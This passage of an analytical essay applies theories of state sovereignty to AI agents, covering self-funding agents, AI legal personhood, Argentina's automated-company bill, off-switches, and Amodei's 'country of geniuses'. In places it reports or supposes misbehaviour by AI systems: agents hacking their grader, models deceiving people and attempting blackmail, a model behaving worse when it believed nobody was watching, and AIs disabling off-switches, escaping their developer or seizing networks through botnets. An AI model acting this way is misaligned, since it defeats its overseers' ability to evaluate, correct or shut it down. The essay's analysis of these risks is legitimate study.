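- At level 2, the agent pays its own costs, but the company that hosts it can still shut it down.
- At level 3, the agent continues through copies, so the loss of one host does not end it.
- At level 4, it also revises its own methods as markets and rules change.

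The threshold for level 2 is E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over a period and C is the total cost of running it, including the model, tools, computers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Revenue from a gift or a speculative currency could meet the threshold for a while, but a tester would want to see whether the agent could earn it again.

No level 4 agent existed when Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026. One developer reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Qu and colleagues also mention a different system that cost about $1 an hour to run. A week of continuous operation would therefore cost about $168, leaving about $32 of the $200 for other costs. Because these figures come from different systems, they show only that a small agent might be close to breaking even.

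Larger jobs were harder. In the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, leading agents completed 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard. Agents have improved a great deal since, so the figure is a poor guide to what they could earn now. Qu and colleagues also found that benchmarks rarely measured both revenue and cost, so a higher success rate alone would not show that an agent could support itself.

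*AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports an experiment with agents that needed energy to keep operating and had limited resources, but received no explicit economic instructions. The agents produced things of value, exchanged resources, gave one another temporary support and negotiated over access to opportunities. Scarcity can therefore lead agents to trade without anyone telling them to. But the experimenters created the scarcity and could change it, so the agents were independent only within an environment that someone else controlled.

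Ownerless agents would still depend on suppliers for electricity, chips, computing power and usually a model, and on customers to buy what they sell. Most existing agents of this type rely on a single source of income, typically speculative digital currencies, so a platform's change of policy can ruin them. Their errors also accumulate over long tasks, and changes they make to themselves can damage existing abilities. Dependence on suppliers is compatible with Westphalian sovereignty, since states also import food and fuel, unless a supplier uses its position to take over decisions.

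Developers may also keep some control over their agents. Qu and colleagues consider three arrangements, in which copies of an agent keep everything they earn, share one fund with the developer, or pay the developer a kind of tax. They expect versions that pay the developer to appear first, because developers want a return. With a shared fund, the developer could restrict the agents by taking the money out. An outsider may therefore have considerable power over early agents sold as "self-sovereign".

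For their analysis, Qu and colleagues assume that the developer sets even a fully self-sovereign agent's highest goal, such as earning money, and that the agent changes only its methods. If no outsider could then change that goal or stop the agent, it would exclude outside authority in fact. Its control would still fail the attribution rule, because it could not change the terms on which it acted.

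### Legal rights and the off-switch

No legal system gives an AI the right to exclude outside authority from its decisions. When software causes harm, courts and regulators consider whether its developers, deployers or operators are responsible. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability case over a teenager's suicide to proceed against a chatbot's developers. Responsibility would be harder to trace if an agent had no owner, but that would not give the agent a right to exclude outside authority.

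Giving such an agent legal personality could increase outside authority over it. Qu and colleagues discuss a limited form of personality under which people could sue the agent, courts could fine it and the law could require it to carry insurance. They would also let authorities freeze or seize its funds, and would keep the people who enabled or profited from it liable, so that nobody could use the agent to escape liability. Companies similarly have legal personality and remain subject to the law of every state where they operate.

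Stronger rights would not change this. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) consider a future AI that the law treats as a natural person with something like a right to continued existence. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, among others, worry that such rights would make it harder to require an off-switch. Alexander and Simon reply that American law could still require one, because courts balance one person's rights against the safety of others. Their off-switch would suspend the system but preserve its weights and state, so that someone could restart it after a safety review. They accept that permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

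Their argument concerns hypothetical systems and American law, but it clarifies the difference between rights and sovereignty. A person with a right to a hearing is still subject to the court that holds it. An AI would have Westphalian sovereignty in law only if it were outside the authority of every court and regulator, and one state could not put it there by granting it rights.

### An attack on the AI's servers

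International law might protect the machines an AI runs on from a foreign attack, but the right would belong to the host state. Suppose an agent with no owner runs on servers in State A, and State B destroys those servers with a cyber operation. If the damage is serious enough, State B has wronged State A, which can demand reparations. The company that owns the servers may also have a claim to compensation, but the agent has none, even though it has lost the most.

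State A would have a stronger complaint if it used the agent to collect taxes, but the agent would still not be a victim in law. A state also does not give an AI rights when it designates data centres as critical infrastructure. Van Benthem notes in the EJIL: Talk! post that such designations impose duties on the operators, such as reducing risks and reporting incidents.

If State A, which hosts the servers, asked State B to destroy them, State B would generally not breach State A's sovereignty, though the effect on the agent would be the same as if State A had not consented. If copies of the agent ran in five countries, each government could decide what to permit on its own territory.

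The harder case is a host state that refuses to act while an agent on its territory harms people elsewhere. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, an October 2026 post on Future of Citizenship, a blog run mainly by Alexander and Simon, raises the question of how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. The main legal obstacle to a foreign raid would be the host state's rights. Whether self-defence could justify the raid would depend partly on whether the harm was grave enough to count as an armed attack and whether the victim could respond to an attack that no state had directed. Even if the raid was unlawful, the right to complain would belong to the host state, which could settle the dispute by agreeing to switch the agent off.

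## Do states recognise the AI, and could they?

No state has recognised an AI system as an equal, so no AI has international legal sovereignty. That could change without any advance in the technology, because governments decide which entities to recognise and have often recognised ones that did not qualify.

### The rule and what recognition brings

Under the rule Krasner describes, states recognise juridically independent territorial entities that can enter into voluntary agreements. An AI system on its developer's servers is not independent, because the developer owns it, and it has no territory. It comes closer to meeting the condition about agreements, since software can already negotiate and accept terms for a user, but a party to a treaty has to make promises of its own.

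According to Philpott, recognition brings legal equality with other states, diplomatic privileges and membership of international organisations. Krasner adds in a 2013 article on recognition that recognised states find it easier to make agreements and get foreign aid, and that their leaders gain prestige. He also observes that nobody has conquered a recognised state in the contemporary world.

International lawyers disagree about what recognition does. On the declaratory theory, an entity that governs a territory and its people effectively and independently is already a state, and other states only acknowledge the fact. On the constitutive theory, it becomes a state only when other states recognise it. An AI therefore cannot be a state under the declaratory theory until it governs land and people, while the constitutive theory leaves more to the choice of existing states. Krasner thinks neither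 theory describes how governments behave.

Each government decides for itself whether to recognise an entity, so some states may recognise it while others do not. When Krasner wrote, only Turkey recognised North Cyprus, five UN members recognised South Ossetia, six recognised Abkhazia, and about half recognised Kosovo. Anyone applying the test to an AI should therefore list the states that recognise it instead of writing "yes" or "no".

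Good evidence of recognition would be a treaty that the AI had concluded in its own name, an envoy whose credentials a government had accepted, or a seat in an organisation of states. Drafting a treaty for a foreign ministry doesn't count, because the AI is working for the ministry. A government that invites an AI company's chief executive to a summit is recognising the company rather than the AI. An office within one state, such as the ministerial title Albania gave Diella, is not recognition either, because ministers serve a state and are not its equals.

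### How states have bent the rule

States have broken the rule by recognising entities that did not meet it and by refusing to recognise others that did. Philpott repeats two of Krasner's examples. The British Dominions, which included Canada and Australia, took part in the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War before they had full independence. India and the Philippines later joined the United Nations while still under colonial rule.

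Most former colonies had the opposite problem. They were independent in law, but many could barely govern. The colonial powers had left behind little infrastructure and few trained officials, and some of the new governments soon collapsed into civil war. Other states still recognised them without hesitation.

Krasner explains this by states' interests. By the end of the 1950s, most colonial powers no longer wanted to rule directly, because it cost them more than it brought in. They still had interests in their former colonies and needed someone there to sign agreements with. Statehood was the only form of political organisation that everyone accepted, and finding an alternative would have taken too much effort. The same thing happened when the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Krasner estimated in 2013 that between a quarter and a third of recognised states lacked either effective domestic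 sovereignty or Westphalian sovereignty.

Somaliland shows that governing well is not enough to win recognition. Other governments had little to gain from recognising a small, poor territory, and many feared that recognising one breakaway region would unsettle borders across Africa. Russia had more to gain from recognising Abkhazia and South Ossetia, because doing so weakened Georgia. It recognised both and persuaded a few allies, including Venezuela and Nicaragua, to do the same.

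### Why a government might recognise an AI

Suppose an AI agent with no owner runs a payment network on which several poor countries depend. Copies of it operate in a dozen states, and no single government can shut it down. A finance minister in one of those countries wants the agent to keep its fees low and to freeze the accounts of an armed group. She has no company to regulate and no foreign government to complain to, so she needs a promise from the agent itself.

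She is in a similar position to the former colonial powers, which also needed a counterpart and did not ask whether it deserved the status. Treaties would suit her because lawyers already know how a party makes one, how it withdraws and what follows if it breaks the terms. The agent might also be more dependable than some recognised governments. If it had kept every agreement for ten years, she would have more reason to trust it than to trust a government that rebels might overthrow next month.

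Rivalry could be another motive for recognition. Suppose the agent had escaped from a company in one state, and that state's government claimed it as stolen property. A hostile government might recognise the agent to embarrass its rival and to obtain the agent's services, much as Russia used recognition against Georgia. Recognition by one state could bring the agent a treaty and an accredited envoy, though not a seat at the United Nations. The recognising state might also protect the agent's servers on its territory.

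This argument relies on Krasner's view that leaders treat the rules of recognition as instruments. If Philpott is right that norms determine which entities can be international actors, the hostile government would have to change those norms first, and other governments might see its declaration as a stunt.

### Why governments would probably refuse

The Dominions, India, the Philippines and the former colonies all had a territory and a human population, though some lacked independence and others lacked effective government. Including them did not require a new kind of state. The Philippines became independent in 1946 and India in 1947, so the United Nations had in effect admitted them early. The Order of Malta is a partial exception, since it has diplomatic relations but no territory. It is still an organisation of human beings, and it ruled Malta until 1798.

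Precedent and most governments' interests both favour refusing to recognise the AI. But if leaders act on interest, precedent may matter little, and a government with enough to gain might recognise the AI even though earlier exceptions had land.

One reason is that software can be copied. Many international organisations give each member one vote, which works because nobody can create new states quickly. If states admitted one agent as an equal, a government with a large data centre could start a thousand more and ask for a seat for each. States could respond by recognising only one entity for each group of agents with the same goals. But they would then have to agree on which agents shared goals, and the government that started the thousand agents would have a strong incentive to dispute the answer.

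Governments would also worry that recognising an agent running abroad would make it harder to object when a rival recognised one running on their own territory. African governments had a similar fear that recognising Somaliland would encourage separatists in their own countries.

Recognition would also make a dangerous agent harder to stop. A government that shuts down an unrecognised agent on its own territory is enforcing its law. If it had recognised the agent as an equal, the agent and its allies could call the shutdown an attack. Governments that want to remain able to shut such agents down therefore have a strong reason not to recognise them.

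A treaty with an AI agent would also be hard to enforce. If a state breaks a treaty, other states can put pressure on its ports, exports and population. An agent might move its money and copies elsewhere. It would still need electricity and computing power, which would give other parties leverage, but they could use it only if they found the machines and agreed to act together.

### Dealing with an AI without recognising it

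The finance minister needs a counterpart, but she does not have to recognise it. Taiwan is the best example of how much an entity can obtain without recognition. When Krasner wrote, about 20 UN members recognised the government in Taipei, and they did so as the government of China. The United States wanted to recognise Beijing but keep essentially normal relations with Taiwan, so in 1979 Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, under which American law treats Taiwan like any other state. Congress also created the American Institute in Taiwan, which functions as an embassy. Taiwan receives significant American military assistance, and by 2013 it had a globalised economy and an income per person of more than $20,000.

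Less powerful entities have also managed without full recognition. Somaliland had a foreign-supported programme against HIV and AIDS, while the rest of Somalia had none. The United States, Canada and almost all members of the European Union recognised Kosovo, and the refusal of 102 other states to do so did not much affect it.

A government could make a similar arrangement with an AI. Its parliament might authorise the central bank to sign an agreement with the payment agent, give the agent a channel for messages and set out what happens if either side breaks the agreement. The minister would get her promise without the government declaring the agent an equal. Governments already sign ceasefires with rebels on this basis. The colonial powers' reasoning therefore counts against recognising the AI, because a special arrangement would probably be less burdensome than recognition, whereas in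 the 1950s every alternative to recognition was more burdensome.

Taiwan is a limited precedent for an AI. Taiwan has an effective government, a large population and the support of a powerful state, and an AI would have to offer something comparably valuable to get such favourable treatment. The arrangement also depends on American law, which Congress can change. An AI that relied on one country's statute would be less secure than a recognised state, which keeps its standing with other governments when one turns against it.

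Taiwan also helps a tester decide what to write in the "in fact" column. An AI can control a network without the right to, but it cannot have recognition that no state has given. It can still have regular dealings with governments that treat it as a counterpart. The tester should record which governments it deals with and on what subjects, and write "nothing" under law. Under the attribution rule, if the AI negotiates on terms that a company sets and can withdraw, the governments are dealing with the company.

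### What recognition could cost

States have often attached conditions to recognition. The major powers required every successor state of the Ottoman Empire, from Greece in 1832 to Turkey in 1923, to accept protections for minorities. After the First World War, they imposed such terms on more than 25 new states as a condition of recognition and membership of the League of Nations. Only Hungary and Czechoslovakia welcomed the terms, Hungary because it wanted protection for Hungarians in other countries and Czechoslovakia because it was committed to liberal values. In the 1990s, European governments led by Germany set similar conditions for the successor states of Yugoslavia.

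The new states would have preferred recognition without interference in how they governed, but the powers did not offer it. The powers feared that ethnic conflict would destabilise the Balkans and the rest of Europe, and they did not want to pay for an occupation. In Krasner's terms, the new states gave up some Westphalian sovereignty to gain international legal sovereignty.

Governments willing to recognise an AI would have similar fears and could set similar conditions. They might demand access to its records, a limit on the number of its copies, or a means of suspending it. The AI could observe a limit on copies and still make its own decisions. But an inspector who could veto its plans would take part in those decisions, as the foreign members of Greece's Control Commission did. Recognition on those terms might improve the AI's standing with states while reducing its control over itself.

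Governments would find the bargain hardest to reach with the agents they most needed to deal with. A government has no reason to offer recognition to an agent it can already direct through the agent's owner or host. Governments do have a reason to bargain with an agent that no one can direct, but they would also want to impose the most intrusive conditions on it, and it would have the least need to accept them.

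Conditions also need enforcement, because an AI could break a promise to open its records, as the new states broke their minority treaties. Governments would be safer with a condition that did not depend on the AI's continued consent, such as government control of access to the machines it ran on.

Philpott's account of the minority treaties suggests a less one-sided arrangement. At Augsburg in 1555 and Westphalia in 1648, European states made promises to one another about religious minorities, so each gave something up and gained something in return. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, western states imposed such promises on eastern ones. Governments that opened their own military and police AI systems to inspection would offer an AI agent an agreement closer to the earlier, reciprocal kind.

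### Legal personality inside one state

Legal personality is different from recognition. A legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued under the law of a particular state. A company in Buenos Aires has this status, and Argentine courts can dissolve it or order it to pay its debts. Argentina has no power to dissolve another state, such as Chile. Foreign courts will generally hear a case brought by an Argentine company, but they treat it as a company under Argentine law, not as Argentina's equal.

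Giving an AI legal personality would therefore not move it towards international legal sovereignty. A government might still want to do so to control the AI. Daniel Vítolo, a former head of Argentina's companies regulator, proposed giving AI legal personality to regulate it, according to Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026). He noted that AI was not yet a subject of law in Argentina.

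### Argentina's bill for AI-run companies

President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 that would replace Argentina's companies law and allow companies to operate with almost no people. Press reports have described the bill as giving AI legal personality, including *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (Pessarini, 2026), which quotes the campaigner Oscar Soria calling the idea irresponsible and dangerous.

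The government's draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), does not support this description. It makes the company a legal person, as existing law does, and treats AI as something the company uses. The draft provides for an "automated company", which is a company of any ordinary type that does its normal business through AI agents or other autonomous algorithms, without employees. Such a company must include the word "Automatizada" in its name and pay from its own assets for any harm its systems cause. The draft also creates the "DAO" (decentralised autonomous organisation), a new type of company that runs wholly or partly on a protocol, a set of technical and governance rules that may be a smart contract.

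According to *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let AI agents own a company with no shareholders. But the draft offers no obvious way to do this. A company needs at least one person who commits to contributing to it, and the member details it must register are those of human beings or legal persons. A DAO must also link every stake to an identified holder. However, companies can own other companies, so the nearest human owner could be several steps away.

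Stanciuc also reports that a DAO would need a human representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. The representative must be human, but the draft does not specify that the promoter must be. It calls the promoter, who signs the founding document and sets up the company, only "the person". The promoter's unlimited liability covers only the obligations of forming and registering the company. Once registered, the company takes over those obligations and the promoter is released from them.

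| Party to a DAO | What the draft requires | Liability if the company causes harm after registration |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Registration, with its protocol identified | All its own assets |
| Legal representative | One or more human beings | Only for deliberate harm, abuse of powers, or breach of the law, the statutes or instructions |
| Promoter | A person who signs the founding document | None as promoter |
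| Members | A known identity | What they agreed to contribute |

Suppose a DAO with assets of $1 million makes a trading error that costs other people $10 million. Those people could recover at most $1 million from the company. If the members had paid their contributions and the representative had done nothing wrong, the other $9 million would be lost unless a court made the company's members or controllers pay. A court could do that if, for instance, they had used the company to break the law, but an honest error might not qualify. Critics who worry about responsibility therefore have a point, even though the AI would gain no rights.

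A human representative does not guarantee human control. The representative binds the company in acts that need a human, but must follow the instructions of whoever manages the company, under rules that the draft borrows from another type of company. If the protocol makes the decisions, the human may do no more than sign them. The tester would then need to ask who wrote the protocol and who can change it. If the members can change it, they have delegated control to it, and that control belongs in their profile.

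The company would also remain under Argentine authority. If it had no physical office, it would have to name the judicial district it submitted to. Officials could demand information from it, but would need a court order to inspect parts of the protocol that were trade secrets or protected intellectual property. The company would have to dissolve if someone changed the protocol so that it no longer identified the members. A court could also dissolve any company whose main continuing business was criminal. An AI running such a company would therefore have less Westphalian sovereignty in law than an agent that no court had yet noticed.

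The bill was still in committee in Congress on 27 September 2026, when Pessarini's report appeared. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, had defended it before senators on 24 June, arguing that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The bill then stalled until the governing party revived the committee debate in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). A separate bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*) also covers automated companies and DAOs, but its title refers to human responsibility.

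### The dispute over AI personhood

The wider dispute is whether an AI itself should ever be a legal person. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose giving an AI rights either because of what it is, as with natural persons such as human beings, or because those rights are useful to everyone else, as with juristic persons such as companies.

They argue that natural personhood requires a unified conscious experience that lasts over time. They think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and would not have the right kind of consciousness even if they were, partly because the systems increasingly work as swarms. A sovereignty test has a similar difficulty in identifying the entity, since a right to continued existence means little until someone can say what has to continue.

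They object to juristic personhood because they expect almost any grant of rights to lead to further grants until machine-run companies have disempowered people. They report that at least four American states prohibit AI personhood, but that Delaware is exploring a single-member company that an AI agent would run entirely. They want natural persons to control AI systems, and AIs to be registered and to make decisions that a court can read, so that nobody can use one to avoid liability. Argentina's draft would partly meet their demand for registration, but a representative who only signed what the protocol decided would not provide the control they want.

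Alexander and Simon are planning for future AI systems that meet the main criteria for natural personhood. They do not propose rights for current systems, which they think fail those criteria. They argue that courts could still require a reversible off-switch, and suggest that rights might make it easier to use. An advanced system that expected people to delete it whenever they liked would have reason to resist being switched off, but it might cooperate if it expected a hearing and a possible restart.

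The suggestion depends on whether the system trusts the court and cares about being restarted. A system that wanted only to finish a task by Friday would gain nothing from a review a month later. The suggestion also does little to address Hoel and Aguirre's worry about machine-run companies, because a company can accumulate money and influence while obeying every shutdown order it receives.

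## Putting the four answers together: worked cases

An entity's answers on the four kinds of sovereignty form a profile, which should not be added up into a score. Communist Poland had recognition but took direction from Moscow, while Somaliland governed itself and had no recognition. Counting the yeses might give them similar scores, although a foreign ministry would have to deal with them quite differently.

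Four yes-or-no answers give 16 possible profiles, and eight of them include recognition. An AI could fit one of those eight only if a government recognised it. Nothing prevents that, as Krasner points out, but no government has done so, which leaves the other eight. If one answer is unknown, two profiles remain possible, and if two are unknown, four do.

### The eight profiles without recognition

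In the table below, "yes" means that the AI has its own control or authority in practice, within a functional domain. Delegated control counts as "no" because it belongs in someone else's profile.

| Interdependence | Domestic | Westphalian | Could an AI reach it? | Would it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Every known system is here, with possible lapses of a few days | Yes, while people keep control of the system |
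| Yes | No | No | Yes, by seizing control of a flow | Rarely, because whoever directs the system can end the seizure |
| No | Yes | No | Perhaps, if people follow its rulings after its owner has disowned them | Only until the owner rewrites it or people stop following it |
| No | No | Yes | Yes, and self-funding agents are the likeliest candidates | Doubtful, because what it reads could redirect it |
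| Yes | Yes | No | Only if outsiders direct some of its decisions and not others | Probably not |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for example by running a network of hijacked computers | Until the owners and several governments act together |
| No | Yes | Yes | Conceivably, as an arbitrator with copies in many countries | Doubtful, for the same reason as the self-funding agent |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No known system is close | Possibly for a long time |

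The second row depends on whether an AI's control of a flow can be its own while someone can still switch the AI off. It can't if someone lent the AI that control, as the bank did in the payments example, but it can if the AI seized it, because then there is no grant to revoke. Seized control is the AI's own from when it imposes a rule that no person chose until someone stops it, so the switch affects how long the control lasts. Few systems would stay in the second row for long. If engineers use the switch, the system returns to the first row, and if the system disables the switch and keeps others out of its decisions, it moves to the sixth.

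An AI could control a border without governing anyone inside it, but it would need some control on the inside. Suppose an AI decides which files may leave a law firm's network. If the lawyers can photograph their screens or carry memory sticks home, the files leave anyway, so the AI has to prevent some conduct inside the firm too. It also has to protect the machine that its filter runs on. This control is not yet domestic sovereignty, because a blocked USB port restrains the lawyers whether or not they accept the AI's right to decide. In Krasner's drugs example, weak borders undermine control at home, and for software, weak control on the inside also undermines the border.

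The fourth row is less stable for software than for states. A state can have open borders and still make its own decisions, since smuggled goods do not change how it is governed. But a language model receives information and instructions through the same channel, so a sentence planted on a web page may change what the agent does next. To keep outsiders out of its decisions, an agent has to screen what it reads, and once it does this reliably, it has some control over what flows in. An agent in the fourth row therefore tends to move to the sixth, and one in the seventh to the eighth.

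Poland under Soviet domination roughly fit the fifth row, except that it also had recognition. Almost no AI system fits this row, because an outsider who directs a system's decisions usually also sets the terms of its control, and the attribution rule then counts both yeses as the outsider's. An agent would be an exception if its lender could veto its spending but could not change its rule for admitting payments.

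Somaliland is the human example of the last row, if it kept foreign governments out of its decisions. An AI in that row might last because people who accept its decisions have less reason to look for ways around them. But it would also be the system other governments had the most reason to bargain with or remove.

### Five cases graded

The next table grades five cases by what holds in fact. If it graded them by what holds in law, every cell would be "nothing". For Diella, that legal grade rests on a single ruling, in a case that Albania's Constitutional Court called unprecedented in the context of AI, according to Albanian Daily News. The last case, the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", is Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's phrase for millions of copies of a future AI that outperforms leading human experts.

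| Case: entity and domain | Interdependence | Domestic | International legal | Westphalian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Diella:** the procurement platform; public tenders | Unknown. No bid that it let in or kept out has come to light | Unknown, probably none. No tender that it decided has come to light | None. It has a title within one government | None. The prime minister is responsible for running it |
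| **Agents of July 2026:** the whole group; the servers they entered | Possible for a few days, by seizure. They had administrators' powers but are not known to have refused anyone entry | None. The agents shared their goals, so they had no separate subjects | None. No state treated them as a party | None. OpenAI set their task and ended their runs |
| **Payment screening (invented):** the software; a bank's cross-border payments | Delegated. It stops payments under rules that the bank and the state set | Delegated. Businesses adapt to its decisions but accept the authority of the bank and the state | None | None. The bank can change or withdraw it |
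| **Self-funding agent (hypothetical):** all its copies; its accounts and rented machines | Some. It decides which payments and messages its accounts accept | None. Its customers buy from it and do not obey it | None | Yes, if no developer, host or stranger can redirect it |
| **Country of geniuses (forecast):** all its copies; their machines and accounts | Delegated if it obeys its owner. Possibly its own if it does not | None if the copies share their goals. Unknown if they do not | None | None if it obeys. Yes if it does not and nobody can correct it |

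Of the first four cases, the payment system handles by far the largest flow, but all of its control belongs to other people. The self-funding agent might control only a bank balance and a few rented computers, but it is the only one of the four that could exclude outside authority. A reader who looked only for large systems would therefore pick the wrong case, because a system's size does not show how independent it is.

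Two of the four answers are unknown for Diella, so it could have any of four profiles. If it has any control, that control is probably delegated.

The answer on domestic sovereignty for the July agents depends on how they cooperated. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes them as acting like a fanatically devoted collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Agents that put the group's result above their own survival fit the standard of shared goals well. Sacrifice can also be a sign of obedience, as when soldiers die under orders, but none of these agents is known to have given orders that others would have preferred to refuse.

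The agents also tried to hack the grader that evaluated their performance. This was the closest they came to challenging OpenAI's authority, because success could have let them influence how their developer judged them. Even then, they would have been deceiving OpenAI rather than excluding its authority, just as a student who changes her marks in the school's records doesn't remove the school's right to mark her.

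Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Such a swarm would belong in the sixth row of the first table, because it would control what passed through other people's machines and nobody would direct it, but the machines' owners would not have accepted its right to be there. The forecast assumes that the agents' abilities grow while their misalignment stays about the same. Developers are trying to prevent that combination, and we can't tell from the July agents' profile whether the developers will succeed.

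### What the word "country" claims

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei imagines a national security adviser who learns that 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, are about to appear somewhere in the world around 2027. They stand for what he calls powerful AI, a model that would be better than a Nobel laureate in most fields. It would use a computer as a remote employee does and work on its own for days or weeks. It would have no body but could operate robots and laboratory equipment. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could work separately or together.

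The adviser has five worries. The country might have hostile aims of its own. Terrorists might use some of its people. A dictator or a company might own all of it. It might trade peacefully and still cause mass unemployment, or it might change the world so quickly that societies became unstable. The list is reasonable as a threat assessment, but different items assume different answers about who makes the country's decisions.

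The items differ most on **Westphalian sovereignty**. The worry about hostile aims depends on the country deciding for itself, while the worries about terrorists and dictators depend on it following instructions, as what Amodei calls "a country of mercenaries". Even that label may overstate its independence, because mercenaries can turn down a contract or change sides, and a perfectly obedient model could do neither.

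By June the imagined country had become something that a state owns. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes a virtual country of 100 million geniuses whose owner could put 10 million of them to work on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, 10 million on weapons research and 10 million on intelligence. He suggests that a nation with such a country would face one without it as Second World War marines would face medieval swordsmen. This virtual country is a colony, because another country owns it and assigns its people their work.

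Amodei's proposals also assume that outsiders can keep authority over AI. The June essay would let governments block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. It also suggests that a court or legal panel might hold an off-switch for autonomous weapons. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines laws that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies and limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves. If such laws worked, outsiders would decide when the country's next generation arrived and what it was like. Amodei also thinks that some undemocratic states with large data centres could expropriate them and use the AIs inside for their own purposes, which would change who controlled those AIs without making them any more independent.

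The answer then depends on whether the geniuses might disobey. Amodei rejects the view that training them to obey makes disobedience impossible, citing laboratory tests in which models deceived people and attempted blackmail. He also rejects the view that training will inevitably make them seek power, which he thinks rests on hidden assumptions about how models pursue goals. He concludes that the risk is real but that nobody knows how large it is.

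Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes recognise that it was being tested. When its researchers altered another model's beliefs so that it thought nobody was evaluating it, the model behaved worse. A model's obedience during tests is therefore weak evidence that its developer would keep authority over it elsewhere. A refusal to obey would be much stronger evidence that the developer would not keep that authority.

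Speed makes an off-switch less reliable. In the adviser's scenario, the country can take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. If ministers spent a day deciding whether to cut the power, the geniuses would have the equivalent of ten days to prepare.

Calling the geniuses a "country" does little to show that they have **interdependence sovereignty**. They have internet access, can order materials and can direct people abroad. These abilities let them act across other people's borders without giving them control over what enters their own data centre. They also depend on goods that others supply. Amodei calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI, and wants the United States to stop selling them to the Chinese Communist Party. Whoever controls the supply of chips has considerable control over how large the country can grow. A botnet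 would weaken that control by giving the geniuses machines that nobody had sold them.

**Domestic sovereignty** requires a population, and it is uncertain whether the copies form a population. If they all have the same goals, they are a single entity by the standard of Arbel and colleagues, and that entity has nobody to govern. If their goals differ, they would need a government or some other way to settle disputes, and the essays do not describe one. Amodei allows that the geniuses could have a very wide range of motives. But he doubts that rival AIs would keep one another in check, because developers use similar training methods and may build most systems from a few base models, so many could fail in the same way. That makes a single entity more likely than a nation with parties and courts.

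The geniuses could still govern human beings. Amodei answers the objection that they have no bodies by noting that people already do a great deal of work for others they have never met. An AI could get people to act for it in the same way. But paying a courier to deliver a parcel gives the sender no other authority over the courier, so Amodei's point supports the control half of domestic sovereignty better than the acceptance half.

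**International legal sovereignty** is absent altogether. The June essay proposes a coalition of democracies whose members would be sovereign states, each with full authority over its own affairs. They would use the geniuses as one means of defending themselves. The November essay welcomes a hotline through which the United States and China would report AI incidents to each other, and AI systems would not take part in those exchanges.

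Amodei uses "country" mainly to make a claim about capacity, meaning how many copies there are, how able they are and how well they can work together. A security adviser has to estimate that first. But the word is misleading if it leads her to assume that the copies share a single will. Whether they do, and whose will it is, would determine whether she should negotiate with them, with their owner or with nobody.

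### The East India Company

The English East India Company is a human organisation that comes closer to the case. Amodei's June essay also mentions it, as one of the companies that captured the state or acquired some of its characteristics. By the nineteenth century it had a private army and a governing structure, and it collected taxes (Singh and Reuel, 2025, *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*).

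At its height, the Company held some of all four kinds of sovereignty, though never in full. It controlled ports and customs houses. It ruled tens of millions of people in Bengal and beyond through courts and tax collectors, though many of them obeyed because they had no choice. Indian rulers signed treaties with it. But European governments settled their wars in India with the British Crown, so its standing as an equal was at best regional. Its officials in Calcutta had great freedom from London because a letter took about six months to arrive.

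In law, the East India Company was a trading company with a royal charter. Elizabeth I granted its first charter on 31 December 1600, giving it a monopoly on English trade beyond the Cape of Good Hope. Charles II's charters added powers that no ordinary merchant had, including the right to coin money, raise troops, and make war and peace with non-Christian rulers.

The Company therefore held much of its power by delegation, under grants from the Crown and the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II. In 1765 the emperor gave the Company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. But the Company's army had defeated his forces the year before, and he had no means of taking the revenue back. Under the attribution rule, the Company's control of Bengal's taxes was delegated by the emperor only in name.

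The British grant was real, because Parliament used its power to revoke it and the Company gave way. Parliament put a government board over the Company's political decisions in 1784, ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813, and took away its territories and army in 1858, after a great rebellion. A tester wants this kind of evidence, but the 1858 revocation came 93 years after the emperor's grant. A tester in Calcutta in 1770 would have found a company that set most of its own terms, and would have had only the charter to suggest that anyone could take its power away.

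The charter gave the Company a lawful claim to act, which it could show to its rivals, its soldiers and the courts, and it identified who could end that claim. No state has given an AI such a charter. Permission to release a model, under rules like those Amodei proposes, would be more like an airworthiness certificate, which allows an airline to fly its aircraft but gives it no governing powers, such as taxation. A closer equivalent would be a law that authorised an AI to run a port, keep part of the customs revenue and hire guards. Such a law would change several entries in the AI's legal record from "nothing" to "delegated".

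An AI that seized the same port without a charter would have a weaker legal position than the Company, but there would be no charter to revoke. Its developer might still be able to shut it down. If not, governments would have to remove it by force or agreement, as the emperor would have had to with the Company.

Unlike an AI, the Company was made up of people who had aims before they had a charter, and many of its officials grew rich at its expense. Nobody had to establish that there were actors in Calcutta, as someone would have to for an AI with the same army and revenue.

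### A present-day technology company

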